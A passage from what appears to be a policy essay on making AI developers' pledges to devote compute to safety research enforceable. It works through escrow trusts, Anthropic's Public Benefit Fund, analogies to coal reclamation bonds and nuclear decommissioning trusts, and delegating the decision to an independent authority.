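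Whether a developer has broken a pledge to devote a set share of its compute to safety can depend on whether that share is measured against research compute or all compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a developer that moves compute out of capability research, leaving 19% of all its compute for capability research and 11% for other research. If all of that other research is safety research, safety gets 37% of research compute but only 11% of all compute. The developer would therefore keep a 25% pledge based on research compute but break one based on all compute. Anthropic's safety share in July was 6% of research compute, which would have to roughly quadruple to reach 25%.

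To check a pledge, outsiders also need figures they can believe and categories they can apply. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and have independent auditors verify the reports. This would let an honest developer prove that it was keeping its promise. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want categories simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on. They would count work of unclear purpose as capability research, so a developer could not use it to meet its safety target.

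Nobody can know years ahead what share will be right, which is an objection to pledging one early. Gan tested simple rules that fix a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, and found that committing early does little harm unless safety research also advances capabilities. Some alignment work does make models more useful, so this exception could matter a great deal.

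Specific pledges are also easier to enforce in court. "At least 25%" is too definite to be puffery, though a promise about the future may still be protected as a forward-looking statement. Neither defense covers a published report that safety research received 27% of research compute last month, because the report gives a specific figure for something that has already happened. If the true figure was 12%, the report is false, whatever the company intended when it made the pledge. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to recommend vague pledges.

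## Can compute for safety research be set aside in advance?

OpenAI's leaders could turn down the Superalignment team's requests for compute because they still controlled the chips. A developer that wants to guard against changing its mind later could give up control of some compute before crunch time. Escrowed compute is computing capacity, or the money for it, that another party controls until stated conditions are met. In the earlier example, the developer would keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it was above 2. Escrow can work without a penalty because the developer cannot decide to keep compute it no longer controls.

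### Forms of escrow

The table lists four ways to reserve compute, from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who holds title | Who can release or divert it | How the developer takes it back | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal budget line | The developer, or the supplier it rents from | The developer's executives | Change the budget | Yes; the Superalignment team had one |
| Prepaid cloud contract | The cloud provider owns the chips; the developer owns the right to use them | The developer's executives, unless the contract limits use | Run other work on the same chips | Common in business; hypothetical as a safety reserve |
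| Capacity or credits owned by an outside trust | The trustees | The trustees, under the trust's terms | Persuade the trustees or a court | Some outside researchers receive donated compute; a trust holding a developer's reserve is hypothetical |
| A trust with a claim that survives insolvency | The trustees, who own the chips or hold a lien on them | The trustees | Same as above, and bankruptcy doesn't help | The legal tools exist; no AI developer appears to have used them this way |

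A developer that signs a prepaid contract for compute is committed to the expense but can usually still choose how to use the chips. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) counts roughly $900 billion of contractual commitments at Anthropic, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A company can have commitments of that size without spending anything on safety research.

The contract could reserve some capacity for safety research and have the cloud provider enforce that restriction. Providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or serving one, according to research that Gan cites, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. Providers also may not want to enforce the restriction. Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic computing capacity, and Zinner reports that they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock after the November share offering, so they profit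 if Anthropic grows faster.

Trustees have a legal duty to follow the trust's terms, and a developer can't cancel an irrevocable trust on its own. But a developer can only give the trust what it owns. Developers rent many of their chips, and they can transfer at most the right to use the rented ones, often only with the supplier's consent. Suppliers also have contractual rights if the developer stops paying rent.

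The trust's claim should also survive the developer's bankruptcy. A bankrupt developer's internal budget disappears, and its unused prepaid capacity can go toward paying creditors. Under US law, creditors generally cannot reach property the developer has already given to a genuine outside trust. A court can undo such a gift if the developer made it while insolvent and within two years of bankruptcy, so the developer should make it while its finances are healthy.

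The cloud provider could also go bankrupt. If the trust has only a contract for capacity, the provider can then refuse to perform it, leaving the trust to claim a share of whatever is left alongside other creditors. Trustees who own the chips can move them to another building, but they will still need electricity and someone to run the machines.

### Why a fixed amount loses value

Suppose a developer puts 20% of today's compute into a trust. If the developer's total compute doubles every year for three years, the reserve will be 20% ÷ 8 = 2.5% of the new total. If the total triples every year, the reserve will be 20% ÷ 27, or about 0.7%.

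By Epoch AI's spending estimates, OpenAI's growth matches the second case, and at Anthropic's fourfold rate the reserve's share would fall to 0.3% in three years. Compute grows even faster than spending if each dollar buys more of it over time.

The reserve can still run every experiment it could run at the start. But newer models are often larger and take more compute to test, and there is more capability research to keep up with. Gan goes further and assumes that how much a lab learns about safety depends on the share of its compute it spends on safety, not on the amount. In that model, a lab whose safety share fell from 20% to 0.7% would learn more slowly even if the amount of compute it spent on safety stayed the same.

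The next table compares a fixed amount with other things a developer could promise. In this example, the developer has 100 units of compute today and its total triples every year, while the price per unit starts at 1 and falls 30% a year. The prices are invented for illustration.

| What the trust holds | Units after three years | Fraction of the developer's 2,700 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units of chips | 20 | 0.7% |
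| The price of 20 units, in cash | 58 | 2.2% |
| A right to 20% of all the developer's compute | 540 | 20% |
| An option to buy 540 units | Up to 540 | Up to 20% |

The trust does better to hold cash than chips because it can wait and buy newer, cheaper chips later. Holding cash could be worse if a shortage drove chip prices up.

A share of the developer's compute grows with the total, but trustees can't take title to chips the developer hasn't bought yet. The developer could instead sign a contract to hand over 20% of each new purchase as it arrives. A missed delivery would then reveal a change of mind years before crunch time, when employees and officials could still respond. The trustees could secure the contract with a lien on the developer's future equipment, though a lender who financed particular chips would usually have first claim on them.

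An option gives the trust the right to buy future compute at a price fixed today. It protects against a shortage, which is quite likely at crunch time, but the trust still needs the money to buy the compute. At the price assumed in the table, 540 units would cost about 185, more than nine times what the original 20 units cost. An option is therefore most useful to a trust that also has a growing source of cash.

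### What compute alone does not buy

Automated research labor requires a model as well as chips, so a trust that holds only chips can't produce any. It could run an older model or one that anyone can download, but it would get less work from each chip than with the latest model. In Gan's 18-month scenario, capability research speeds up tenfold. If safety research did too, a trust with only the starting model would end the period working at a tenth of the rate it could have reached with the latest one.

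The trust also needs the developer's internal code. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would let companies meet a required safety minimum partly by donating compute to outside nonprofits. Companies that did the safety research themselves would have to publish most of the code and results, which would discourage them from using the compute for secret capability research. The proposal acknowledges that a company might keep its best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to prevent leaks, in which case researchers would learn less about its actual models.

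Security is another obstacle. A trust's own data center might not qualify to hold a model as closely guarded as OpenAI's Astra, and the trust's researchers might not have clearance to use it. Training and vetting people takes months, so the trust would have to hire them well before crunch time and pay them while they waited.

The simplest solution is for the trust to own the compute but leave it inside the developer's facilities, where the developer's safety researchers can use it with the newest model and the real code. But the developer would still employ the researchers and could defeat the escrow by reassigning them. The trust could instead hold credits for running the developer's models, with a contract entitling it to the most capable model the developer uses internally. Credits are less useful for interpretability, which requires looking inside the model as well as sending it questions.

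### Additionality

Additionality is the extent to which promised safety work adds to what the developer would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends 6% of its research compute on safety, about what EconoTimes reported for Anthropic in one week of July, and an escrow adds 10 percentage points. If the developer keeps up its own work, the safety share rises to 16%. If it cuts its own 6 points because the escrow seems to provide enough safety work, the share rises only to 10%, a net gain of 4 points.

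The developer could make such a cut in good faith. A manager dividing scarce chips among several teams will naturally give fewer to the team that has an outside supply. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be at an AI developer, so the 6-point cut is only an illustration.

A contract could require the developer to keep its own safety share at 6% or more. But the escrow's net gain depends on how much the developer would have devoted to safety at crunch time without it, which may be more than it devotes today. Suppose the developer would have raised its own share to 12% without the escrow, but instead keeps it at the required 6%. The total, including the escrowed compute, is then 16%, so the net gain is only 4 points even though the developer has obeyed the contract.

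A developer that expects its baseline to be measured also has a reason to keep it low until then. A one-year average would be harder to influence than one week's data, and the outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to host could track it. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on pacing, so even an accurate baseline could soon be out of date.

### Idle chips, or safety research now?

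Compute cannot be stored. A chip that sits idle for three years does no more work in the fourth year than one that ran throughout, and by then both are old, so an idle reserve is a very expensive way to prepare for crunch time. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 30. Leaving a fifth of what that money buys unused would waste roughly $14 billion in one year.

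Some chips are idle even without a reserve. In the sample disclosure that Larsen and Dean use to illustrate their proposal, 7% of a company's compute is idle. A developer could not simply count this as its reserve, since chips may be idle because they are broken or between jobs. Adding an unused 20% reserve would bring the idle share to 27%.

The developer could avoid most of the waste by renting the reserve to customers on short contracts until the trust needs it. But it would lose that revenue when the rentals ended at crunch time, so the developer would again be tempted to keep the compute unless the trustees could end the rentals themselves. The reserve also should not be used for capability research in the meantime, because that would bring crunch time closer.

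A large reserve is also dangerous if it is released for the wrong purpose. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement to slow down could leave a lot of compute unused, and that this "dry tinder" could feed very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. One developer's reserve is smaller, but it could cause the same problem if executives took it back during a race.

Releasing the reserved chips early would rarely look like a broken promise at the time, because the chips lose value every month and somebody will always have a worthwhile use for them, such as a security emergency or a safety test that is holding up a product. Trustees could require public notice and a waiting period before any early release, but they would still have to refuse worthwhile requests for years.

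Chip time that goes unused is lost, so a developer should at least use its reserved chips for safety research now, and set aside future chips or money for crunch time. Money, unlike chip time, can be either spent now or saved.

Gan gives some support to spending early, since safety knowledge protects against more danger the sooner a lab has it. In the main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety, with more of it early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. But "early" here means early in an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate coding, so the result is little evidence on whether to spend the money years before that.

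The case for waiting is that later AI researchers will get more from each chip. The AI Futures Project argues that time gained late in the transition is worth much more than time gained early, because smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In the table above, a dollar saved for three years buys 2.9 times as much compute. If AI researchers also get ten times as much work from each unit of compute, the dollar buys 29 times as much research.

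That figure exaggerates the benefit of waiting, since results have to arrive in time to make a model safer. Someone also has to work out how to check the output of AIs that do safety research before relying on them. And the developer might break its promise and never spend the saved money on safety, whereas it can't take back research it has already published. The best arrangement is probably to combine steady spending now with a legally protected claim on compute at crunch time.

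### Compute donated to outside researchers

Companies and nonprofits already provide compute to safety researchers outside the leading developers. In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million of compute over five years to academic labs in Britain that study the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The researchers will receive computing capacity from British cloud companies instead of grant money, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), so they can't use the pledge to pay staff.

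Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it has less reason than an AI developer to want this compute back for a race. Nvidia cannot reclaim a year's capacity once the researchers have used it, but capacity for later years still depends on Nvidia keeping its word. The pledge is also small, at $50 million a year, or about 0.07% of what Anthropic's contracts require the company to pay in the year from September 30.

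The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers outside researchers free use of 80 A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The center describes a need much like the access problem, saying that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, which are expensive and awkward to run. Because a nonprofit runs the program, an AI developer's executives can't move the chips to their next product. The program is also an example of setting aside a fixed amount, which stays at 80 chips while the developers buy vastly more.

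Neither program reserves anything for crunch time. They are better examples of spending early, and they show that handing over control of compute is practical on a small scale.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

The largest recent arrangement sets aside shares instead of compute. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced on October 18 that the company was committing 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compared the announcement with the registration statement that followed eight days later, and found that the statement described the shares as already contributed and did not mention a vote.

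The fund received 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70 billion at the $83 offering price. That is almost as much as Anthropic's contractual commitments for the following year. A trust with that much money could pay for a great deal of safety research, although selling so many shares would take time. Shares also solve part of the growth problem, because if the company's value rises as fast as its compute, 5% of the shares will buy about the same fraction of its compute later as they would today.

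However, Anthropic has other plans for the fund. The announcement mentions large donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers who lose out because of AI. It says Anthropic keeps safety research inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund could support outside safety research, but nothing announced so far requires it to.

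Anthropic also still controls the shares, so the fund is close to an internal budget line on the scale of the first table. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) calls it "a new entity within the company". Anthropic's board decides who gets the money until it approves a governance structure for the fund. Token Runner reports that the registration statement says the shares may be donated, transferred or sold.

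The ownership structure also postpones the cost to stockholders. They are no poorer when a company moves its own shares into a subsidiary it owns, only when shares or money leave the subsidiary for someone else. Accordingly, Anthropic doesn't count the fund's shares as outstanding in its accounts while the subsidiary holds them. The fund's main decisions are therefore still to come, as they are with a reallocation pledge.

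Later additions are even less certain. Each requires the share price to rise 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offering price, so the first target is $124.50. The price must close above the target on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also exceed the target. Even then, the board "may, in its discretion" add up to 2%, but it is not obliged to add anything.

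The board has some independence from management. Anthropic gives a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect a majority of the directors, and describes its trustees as having no financial interest in the company. That makes the board less likely to let the fund be diverted without good reason. But the same directors oversee the rest of the business, and would have to weigh a large gift against the company's other needs.

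Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will be dedicated to the public good. That total includes the co-founders' promises to give away 80% of their holdings and a program that matches employees' pledges, so only 5% is new. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test of the company's broader promises comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

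Anthropic could turn part of the fund into a strong commitment by giving shares irrevocably to independent trustees, limiting their use to safety research and making the later 2% additions automatic. Shares would still be a risky reserve, because stockholders are paid last in bankruptcy and the shares could lose most of their value if the company failed. Trustees who held only these shares might also hesitate to enforce a promise if doing so would lower the share price. They would therefore do better to sell some of the shares early and buy claims on compute from several suppliers.

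## What do mine reclamation bonds and nuclear decommissioning trusts show?

Coal companies and nuclear plant owners must make promises much like a reallocation pledge. A coal company profits while it mines and must restore the land afterward. A nuclear plant's owner sells electricity for decades and must then dismantle a radioactive reactor. By the time the work is due, the site has stopped earning money, and the company may be unwilling or unable to pay.

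*Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, a law review article, describes how companies escape cleanup duties by delaying the work, selling the site to a weaker firm or going bankrupt. To justify delay, a company can argue that better technology will make the work cheaper, or that it may need the site again. In 2024, more than 1,000 offshore oil and gas wells in US federal waters were overdue for cleanup, and over 80% of them had produced nothing for more than ten years. An AI developer that is due to redirect AI labor to safety research could similarly argue that next year's AI systems will be better at that research and that it needs the chips in the meantime.

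Ordinary contracts did not solve the problem. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal & Mining Co.* (1962), a coal company had promised to restore an Oklahoma couple's farm after mining it but did not do so. A jury awarded the couple $5,000 for the cleanup, but the state's supreme court cut the award to $300, the fall in the farm's market value. A court could likewise base damages for a broken reallocation pledge on the other party's loss rather than the cost of the promised research.

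A bond avoids this argument because the parties settle the amount in advance. West Virginia began requiring bonds from strip miners in 1939, and Congress required them for coal mining nationwide in the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977.

### How a coal company posts a bond

The law is in the U.S. Code's *Performance bonds* and neighboring sections. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how regulators apply it. The process has six steps:

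1. The company applies for a permit with a plan for mining the land and restoring it. Even after approving the application, the regulator withholds the permit until the company files a bond.
2. The regulator sets the amount. It must be enough for the regulator to complete the restoration itself if the company defaults.
3. The company adds to the bond before it mines more land, and the regulator adjusts the amount when expected costs change.
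4. Inspectors make an average of one complete inspection every quarter and one partial inspection every month.
5. Once the company has filled and regraded the land and controlled its drainage, it can apply to recover 60% of the bond. It can recover more after plants are growing, and the rest after it has shown for five years, or ten in dry regions, that they survive. The regulator inspects the site before releasing money.
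6. If the company defaults, the regulator collects the bond and spends it on restoring the land. The company still owes any shortfall.

Releasing the bond in stages gives the company a reason to keep working, as long as the remaining bond is always larger than what the company would save by abandoning the work.

Regulators can raise a bond most easily while the company is healthy. One regulator asked a company mining Navajo land for another $5.7 million, partly because the original estimate had left out costs such as moving equipment, and the company provided it. In 2014, Utah's regulator asked for another $195,000 from a company that had stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013, but the company never provided it.

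### Who pays after a default

Regulators held about $10.2 billion in bonds for coal mines in 2017. The table shows the main forms.

| Form | Who pays if the company defaults | Amount held in 2017 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | A surety company, which charges the mining company for its guarantee | $7.8 billion | The surety company can fail |
| Collateral | The regulator draws on cash, securities, letters of credit or property pledged in advance | $1.2 billion | It ties up the company's money or credit, and some assets can lose value |
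| Self-bond | The mining company itself | $1.2 billion | The company may be insolvent |
| Pooled fund | A shared fund, mostly financed by fees on each ton of coal, supplements smaller individual bonds | Not counted separately | Several members may fail together |

Surety companies sometimes fail. After one went bankrupt or became insolvent, Alabama had collected only $127,000 of $760,000 in bonds by May 2017. GAO still rated surety bonds as much less risky for the government than self-bonds.

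In the running example, the developer would gain 2 by breaking its promise, so a cash bond of 3 deters it. A self-bond of 3 is only another promise by the same developer. If the developer will be insolvent when the bond falls due and the bondholder recovers 30% of what it is owed, the self-bond is worth 0.9, too little to deter the breach.

Whether the self-bond deters the breach depends on how likely insolvency is. With a 40% chance of insolvency, its expected value is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 2.16, which is just enough, but at 50% the value falls to 1.95, which is too little. Even these figures overstate the deterrent, because any money recovered from an insolvent company comes mostly at the expense of its other creditors, and its owners may already have lost their entire stake.

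A surety bond would still pay the full 3 in this case, so it protects the people who need the work done. It does less to deter a developer that expects to be insolvent, unless the surety company has taken collateral beforehand.

### The coal bankruptcies

Three of the largest US coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, when they had about $2 billion in self-bonds. Regulators had accepted those bonds because the companies passed financial tests. For example, a company with a record of solvency could qualify with a net worth of $10 million if its self-bonds did not exceed a quarter of its US net worth. But the tests relied on past accounts, and a state might not know how much a company had self-bonded elsewhere.

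In 2015, Wyoming found that one company no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond. The company filed for bankruptcy without replacing it. Wyoming let the company keep mining without a valid bond because it judged that the company was more likely to restore the land if it stayed in operation. In return for holding off enforcement, the state would get a priority claim of $61 million if the company was liquidated. That was about 15% of the self-bond. At the same rate, a self-bond of 3 would be worth 0.45.

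Wyoming also faced a time-inconsistency problem. A strict bonding rule is useful before a company gets into trouble, but enforcing it afterward can destroy the income that would have paid for the cleanup. A regulator might hesitate to collect on an AI developer's self-bond for a similar reason, if collecting would also stop the developer's safety research.

The Wyoming company did replace its self-bond about 17 months after the order. GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding. According to Courthouse News, a spokesman for the National Mining Association objected that GAO had not cited a single self-bonded company that failed to restore its land. That is fair about self-bonds, since the three bankrupt companies had replaced theirs or were expected to. But *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* cites research by the law professors Joshua Macey and Jackson Salovaara, who found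 that four large coal companies had used bankruptcy to discharge or avoid $1.9 billion in cleanup obligations.

Other kinds of bonds can also be too small. Coal companies forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required restoration in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. In the rest, regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough. Some bonds fell short because the company had departed from its mining plan, and others because the mine had caused water pollution that the cost estimate had not included.

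Oil and gas regulators hold a much smaller share of expected cleanup costs. A 2024 audit found that Colorado held at most 9% of the $6.8 billion to $8.5 billion needed to plug its wells. For offshore platforms, the federal government held $3.5 billion against expected costs of $40 billion to $70 billion. Governments set these requirements under pressure from the industries that must meet them, and any government that required bonds from AI developers would face the same pressure.

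### Do bonds change what companies do?

A bond can pay for cleanup without making a company more careful. The best evidence that it can do both comes from Texas, which began requiring a bond from every oil and gas producer in 2001. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared firms before and after they had to comply. Each firm's deadline was its next annual license renewal, and renewal dates were spread through the year for reasons unrelated to the rule. Boomhower could therefore separate the rule's effect from other changes in the industry.

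An earlier version, in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), found that about 6% of producers left the market immediately, raising the exit rate by almost 70%. Most of the firms that left were small, and they were more likely than other firms to have poor environmental records. The smallest 80% of the remaining firms cut oil production by about 4% on average. Fewer firms left wells unplugged, and well blowouts and violations of water-protection rules fell substantially.

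Boomhower's explanation is that a firm with few assets has little to lose from an accident that costs more than the firm owns. A surety company's premium makes such a firm pay for that risk in advance. By contrast, the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports no meaningful change in large drillers' violations of water rules.

Although leading AI developers are very large companies, a bond could still change their behavior as it did that of small drillers in Texas, because a catastrophe could cost more than even the largest developer owns. A more serious difficulty than their size is that the surety company can reward care with a lower premium only if it can observe that care. If it cannot tell useful safety research from useless work, it will charge developers the same premium for either. The bond would then raise developers' operating costs without giving them much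 reason to do better research.

Companies can also transfer an obligation to someone else. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to lower-revenue firms, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after a transfer. An AI developer might similarly move its best models to an affiliate that had made no pledge. The developer's bond should therefore cover affiliates and anyone who acquires the models.

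### Nuclear decommissioning trusts

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes plant owners arrange money for decommissioning, which means dismantling a reactor and reducing the radioactivity until the land is safe for other uses. NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, also known as 10 CFR 50.75, sets a minimum amount. For a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, with a thermal power of *P* megawatts between 1,200 and 3,400, the minimum in millions of 1986 dollars is

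75 + 0.0088 × *P*.

A 2,000-megawatt reactor therefore needs $92.6 million, and any reactor of 3,400 megawatts or more needs $105 million. Boiling-water reactors have a higher minimum. Owners update the figure every year by multiplying it by at least

0.65 × *L* + 0.13 × *E* + 0.22 × *B*,

where *L*, *E* and *B* measure how much the costs of labor, energy and waste burial have risen. If burial became twice as expensive and nothing else changed, the minimum would rise by 22%. At the end of 2024, many large pressurized-water reactors had a minimum of about $550 million, according to NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report*.

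A nuclear plant's owner can deposit the whole cost of decommissioning before the plant starts or build up a fund while it runs. The owner can also use surety bonds, insurance, contracts that oblige electricity buyers to pay, or a guarantee from a company that passes a financial test. Such a guarantee has some of the weakness of a self-bond. Government owners may be able to state that they will obtain the money when they need it.

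A nuclear plant's owner can fund decommissioning entirely through gradual payments only if regulated electricity rates, or a charge that customers cannot avoid, will bring in the money. The trust for Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia that entered service in 2023, held $39 million at the end of 2024, against a required minimum of $549 million. It has until 2062 to accumulate the rest. An AI developer's customers can leave, so by the NRC's reasoning the developer should pay in advance or get an outside guarantee.

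A nuclear decommissioning fund must be outside the reactor owner's administrative control. If the owner is not a regulated utility, it may not manage the fund's investments, and the trustee may not invest directly in the securities of the owner or other reactor operators. Before decommissioning begins, the NRC must get 30 working days' notice of most withdrawals and can object. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would fail the rules on control and investments because Anthropic controls it and it holds Anthropic's shares.

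Owners report on their funds at least every two years, and every year once a plant is within five years of closing. If a report shows a shortfall, the owner must correct it before the next report is due. *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Reports* (Kock, 2026) reports no shortfalls at the 94 operating reactors, whose funds held about $84 billion at the end of 2024. Funds for 23 reactors already in decommissioning held another $11.5 billion.

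That record is impressive, though the NRC's test allows funds a long time to grow. Kock acknowledges that the formula gives the bulk of the decommissioning cost rather than the actual cost. Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania held $360 million and expected to have $415 million at closure, against an estimated cost of $921 million. The NRC did not count this as a shortfall because it also considers investment earnings during decommissioning, which can last 60 years. At 2% a year above inflation, $415 million would take about 40 years to reach $921 million if none of it were spent.

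Oversight of spending is weaker than oversight of the balances. In 2023 and 2024, NRC inspectors found that the owners of four closed plants had spent a total of $266,000 from their funds on work unrelated to decommissioning. In *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight*, written for the NRC's inspector general, Nuehring (2025) judged the agency's oversight adequate overall but noted that these inspectors had no financial training. The agency also rarely used its spot-check program. Of 62 spending reports that could be compared with estimates, 49 showed higher costs, and 11 of those included no explanation.

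The misspent money was about 0.002% of what the closed plants' funds held. The funds could lose more if an owner changed its plans for a plant. The owner of Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan, kept withdrawing money after deciding to restart the plant. It told the NRC that the withdrawals reimbursed it for earlier decommissioning work. Nuehring found no rule requiring owners to explain such withdrawals. Trustees holding compute for safety research would need to know in advance what to do with it if the developer's plans changed.

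The Zion plant near Chicago shows that a trust can pay for all of a plant's decommissioning even if the original owner does not do the work. The plant closed in 1998, and in 2010 its owner, Exelon, transferred the license and the decommissioning fund to a company specializing in dismantling reactors. By late 2023 the NRC had released almost all of the land for unrestricted use. The spent fuel is still there in a guarded storage area, but the NRC's minimum funding amounts have never covered removing spent fuel.

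### Where the comparison fails

Zion's contractor could finish because people had agreed on what "finished" meant. Inspectors can measure the radioactivity remaining at a nuclear site and count the trees on a restored mine. West Virginia, for example, requires at least 500 woody plants per acre on land that is to become forest. Nobody can give a similar test for safety research, so a developer could use all the compute it promised and still not know whether its next model was safe.

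Mining companies have one open-ended duty, treating polluted water, which can continue indefinitely. Surety bonds are poorly suited to it because they are designed for shorter jobs with a clear end, so some states instead use trust funds that provide a steady income. The law also forbids regulators to approve a new coal mine if they expect it to cause long-term water pollution. Water treatment is the closest parallel in mining to AI safety research, but regulators try to keep companies from creating the need for it.

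Safety research also has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent, whereas mined land is still worth restoring ten years late. Utah collected its bond in 2017, five years after the mining stopped, but Gan's scenario lasts only 18 months. If a bondholder collected the money only after a developer released a dangerous model, the research it paid for would probably come too late.

Replacing the developer would be difficult too. A contractor can reclaim a mine with ordinary equipment, but researchers who take over a developer's safety work may lack its newest models and internal code. They could use the forfeited money to study another company's models, but that would help only if the results also applied to the defaulting developer's models.

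A bond can also fail because the company that posted it has grown rich. A mine is usually worth little when cleanup falls due, but an AI developer might be richer at crunch time than ever before. By then, it could gain far more by breaking its promise than it would lose by forfeiting a bond fixed years earlier.

### A bond for an AI developer

A developer's bond has to be large enough to deter a breach and, if it fails to, large enough to pay for the missing research. To deter a breach, it must satisfy

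bond × share the developer actually pays × chance that the bondholder collects > gain from the breach.

Suppose the developer has deposited the full 3 in cash, but inspection is so weak that the bondholder has only a 60% chance of collecting. The expected penalty is then 1.8, which is less than the gain of 2. The bond would have to exceed about 3.3 to deter the developer from breaking its promise. With better inspection, a smaller bond would be enough.

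Paying for the research could require a much larger bond than deterring a breach. If an outside laboratory would need 8 to do the missing work, a bond of 3 would deter the breach but pay for less than half of the research if the developer defaulted anyway. A bond of 8 would do both today. If the gain from a breach later rose to 20, the developer would need to have more than 20 at stake to be deterred.

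The bond should therefore grow automatically as the developer does. A regulator that waited until crunch time to ask for more would face a much more powerful company. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* proposes holding back part of the profit from a damaging activity until the company has completed the cleanup. A similar rule for AI could hold back a fixed fraction of a developer's revenue. Five percent of the annual revenue rate Anthropic reached in May 2026 would be about $2.4 billion a year. Revenue could still grow more slowly than the gain from breaking the promise, so the fraction might also have to rise with capability.

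Because safety research has no agreed endpoint, the bondholder would have to return the deposit based on effort rather than results. Each month, the bondholder could return part of it if inspectors confirmed that the developer had used the promised share of its research compute for safety. This would make the bond enforceable, but it would not ensure that the research was good.

The release schedule should also differ from the one for coal. Regulators can return 60% of a coal bond early because moving earth is usually the most expensive part of reclamation. A developer's temptation to break its promise is likely to be greatest near the end, when its models are most valuable, so most of its money should stay in the bond until the end.

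Three features of both industries' arrangements transfer best to AI: companies pay early, the money goes into accounts they do not control, and someone else sets the amount. A developer could go further than a mining company by handing over some of the compute and model access in advance, through the kinds of escrow described earlier. Outside researchers could then start work without waiting for a default, and the cash bond would cover the work that only the developer could do.

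## Can the decision be handed to an independent body?

A bond leaves the developer to decide at crunch time whether its promise is still worth keeping. The developer could instead give that decision to someone less tempted to break the promise. To escape the inflation problem that Barro and Gordon described, many countries have done this with monetary policy, handing it to a central bank that politicians can't instruct.

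### Choosing someone who cares more

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the simplest version, which uses Barro and Gordon's formula and the numbers from earlier, the government chooses inflation of 2 and bears a cost of 2. A banker who gives the harm from inflation twice as much weight would choose inflation of 1. The public would expect that, and the cost to society, measured by society's weights, would fall to 0.5.

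That formula alone implies that a stricter banker is always better, but Rogoff's model also includes shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, which a central bank can soften by letting inflation move for a while. A banker who cares too much about inflation won't do this, so employment swings more. A little extra strictness removes much of the constant inflation and barely worsens the response to shocks. Each further increase removes less inflation and worsens the response more. Rogoff found that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite.

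A developer could likewise appoint an authority that multiplies the gains from safety research by some weight *w*. In the running example those gains are D = 6, so the authority reallocates when

6 × *w* > C.

With *w* = 1.5, the authority values reallocation at 9, so it orders reallocation at a cost of 8, where the developer would refuse. If the cost turns out to be 20, *w* would have to exceed 3.3 for the authority to order it.

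A very strict authority can leave the developer worse off than having none. Suppose reallocation has an 80% chance of costing 8 and a 20% chance of costing 20, and that recruits and officials give goodwill in proportion to the chance of reallocation.

| Who decides | Reallocates at C = 8 | Reallocates at C = 20 | Expected goodwill | Expected net cost of reallocating | Developer's expected total |
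|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer (*w* = 1) | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An authority with *w* = 1.5 | Yes | No | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| An authority with *w* = 4 | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4.4 | −0.4 |

Society would prefer an even stricter authority. If reallocation lowers everyone's losses by 60, it is worth doing at a cost of 20, and the authority's weight should be 10. A developer that picks the authority for its own benefit will not choose that weight. Voluntary delegation can therefore address time inconsistency, but it leaves most of the externality in place.

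One advantage of an authority over a fixed penalty is that it can respond to new information. If safety research turned out to be nearly useless, with D = 1, an authority with *w* = 1.5 would leave the compute where it was. A large enough bond would still push the developer to reallocate it.

### Paying for results, and McCallum's objection

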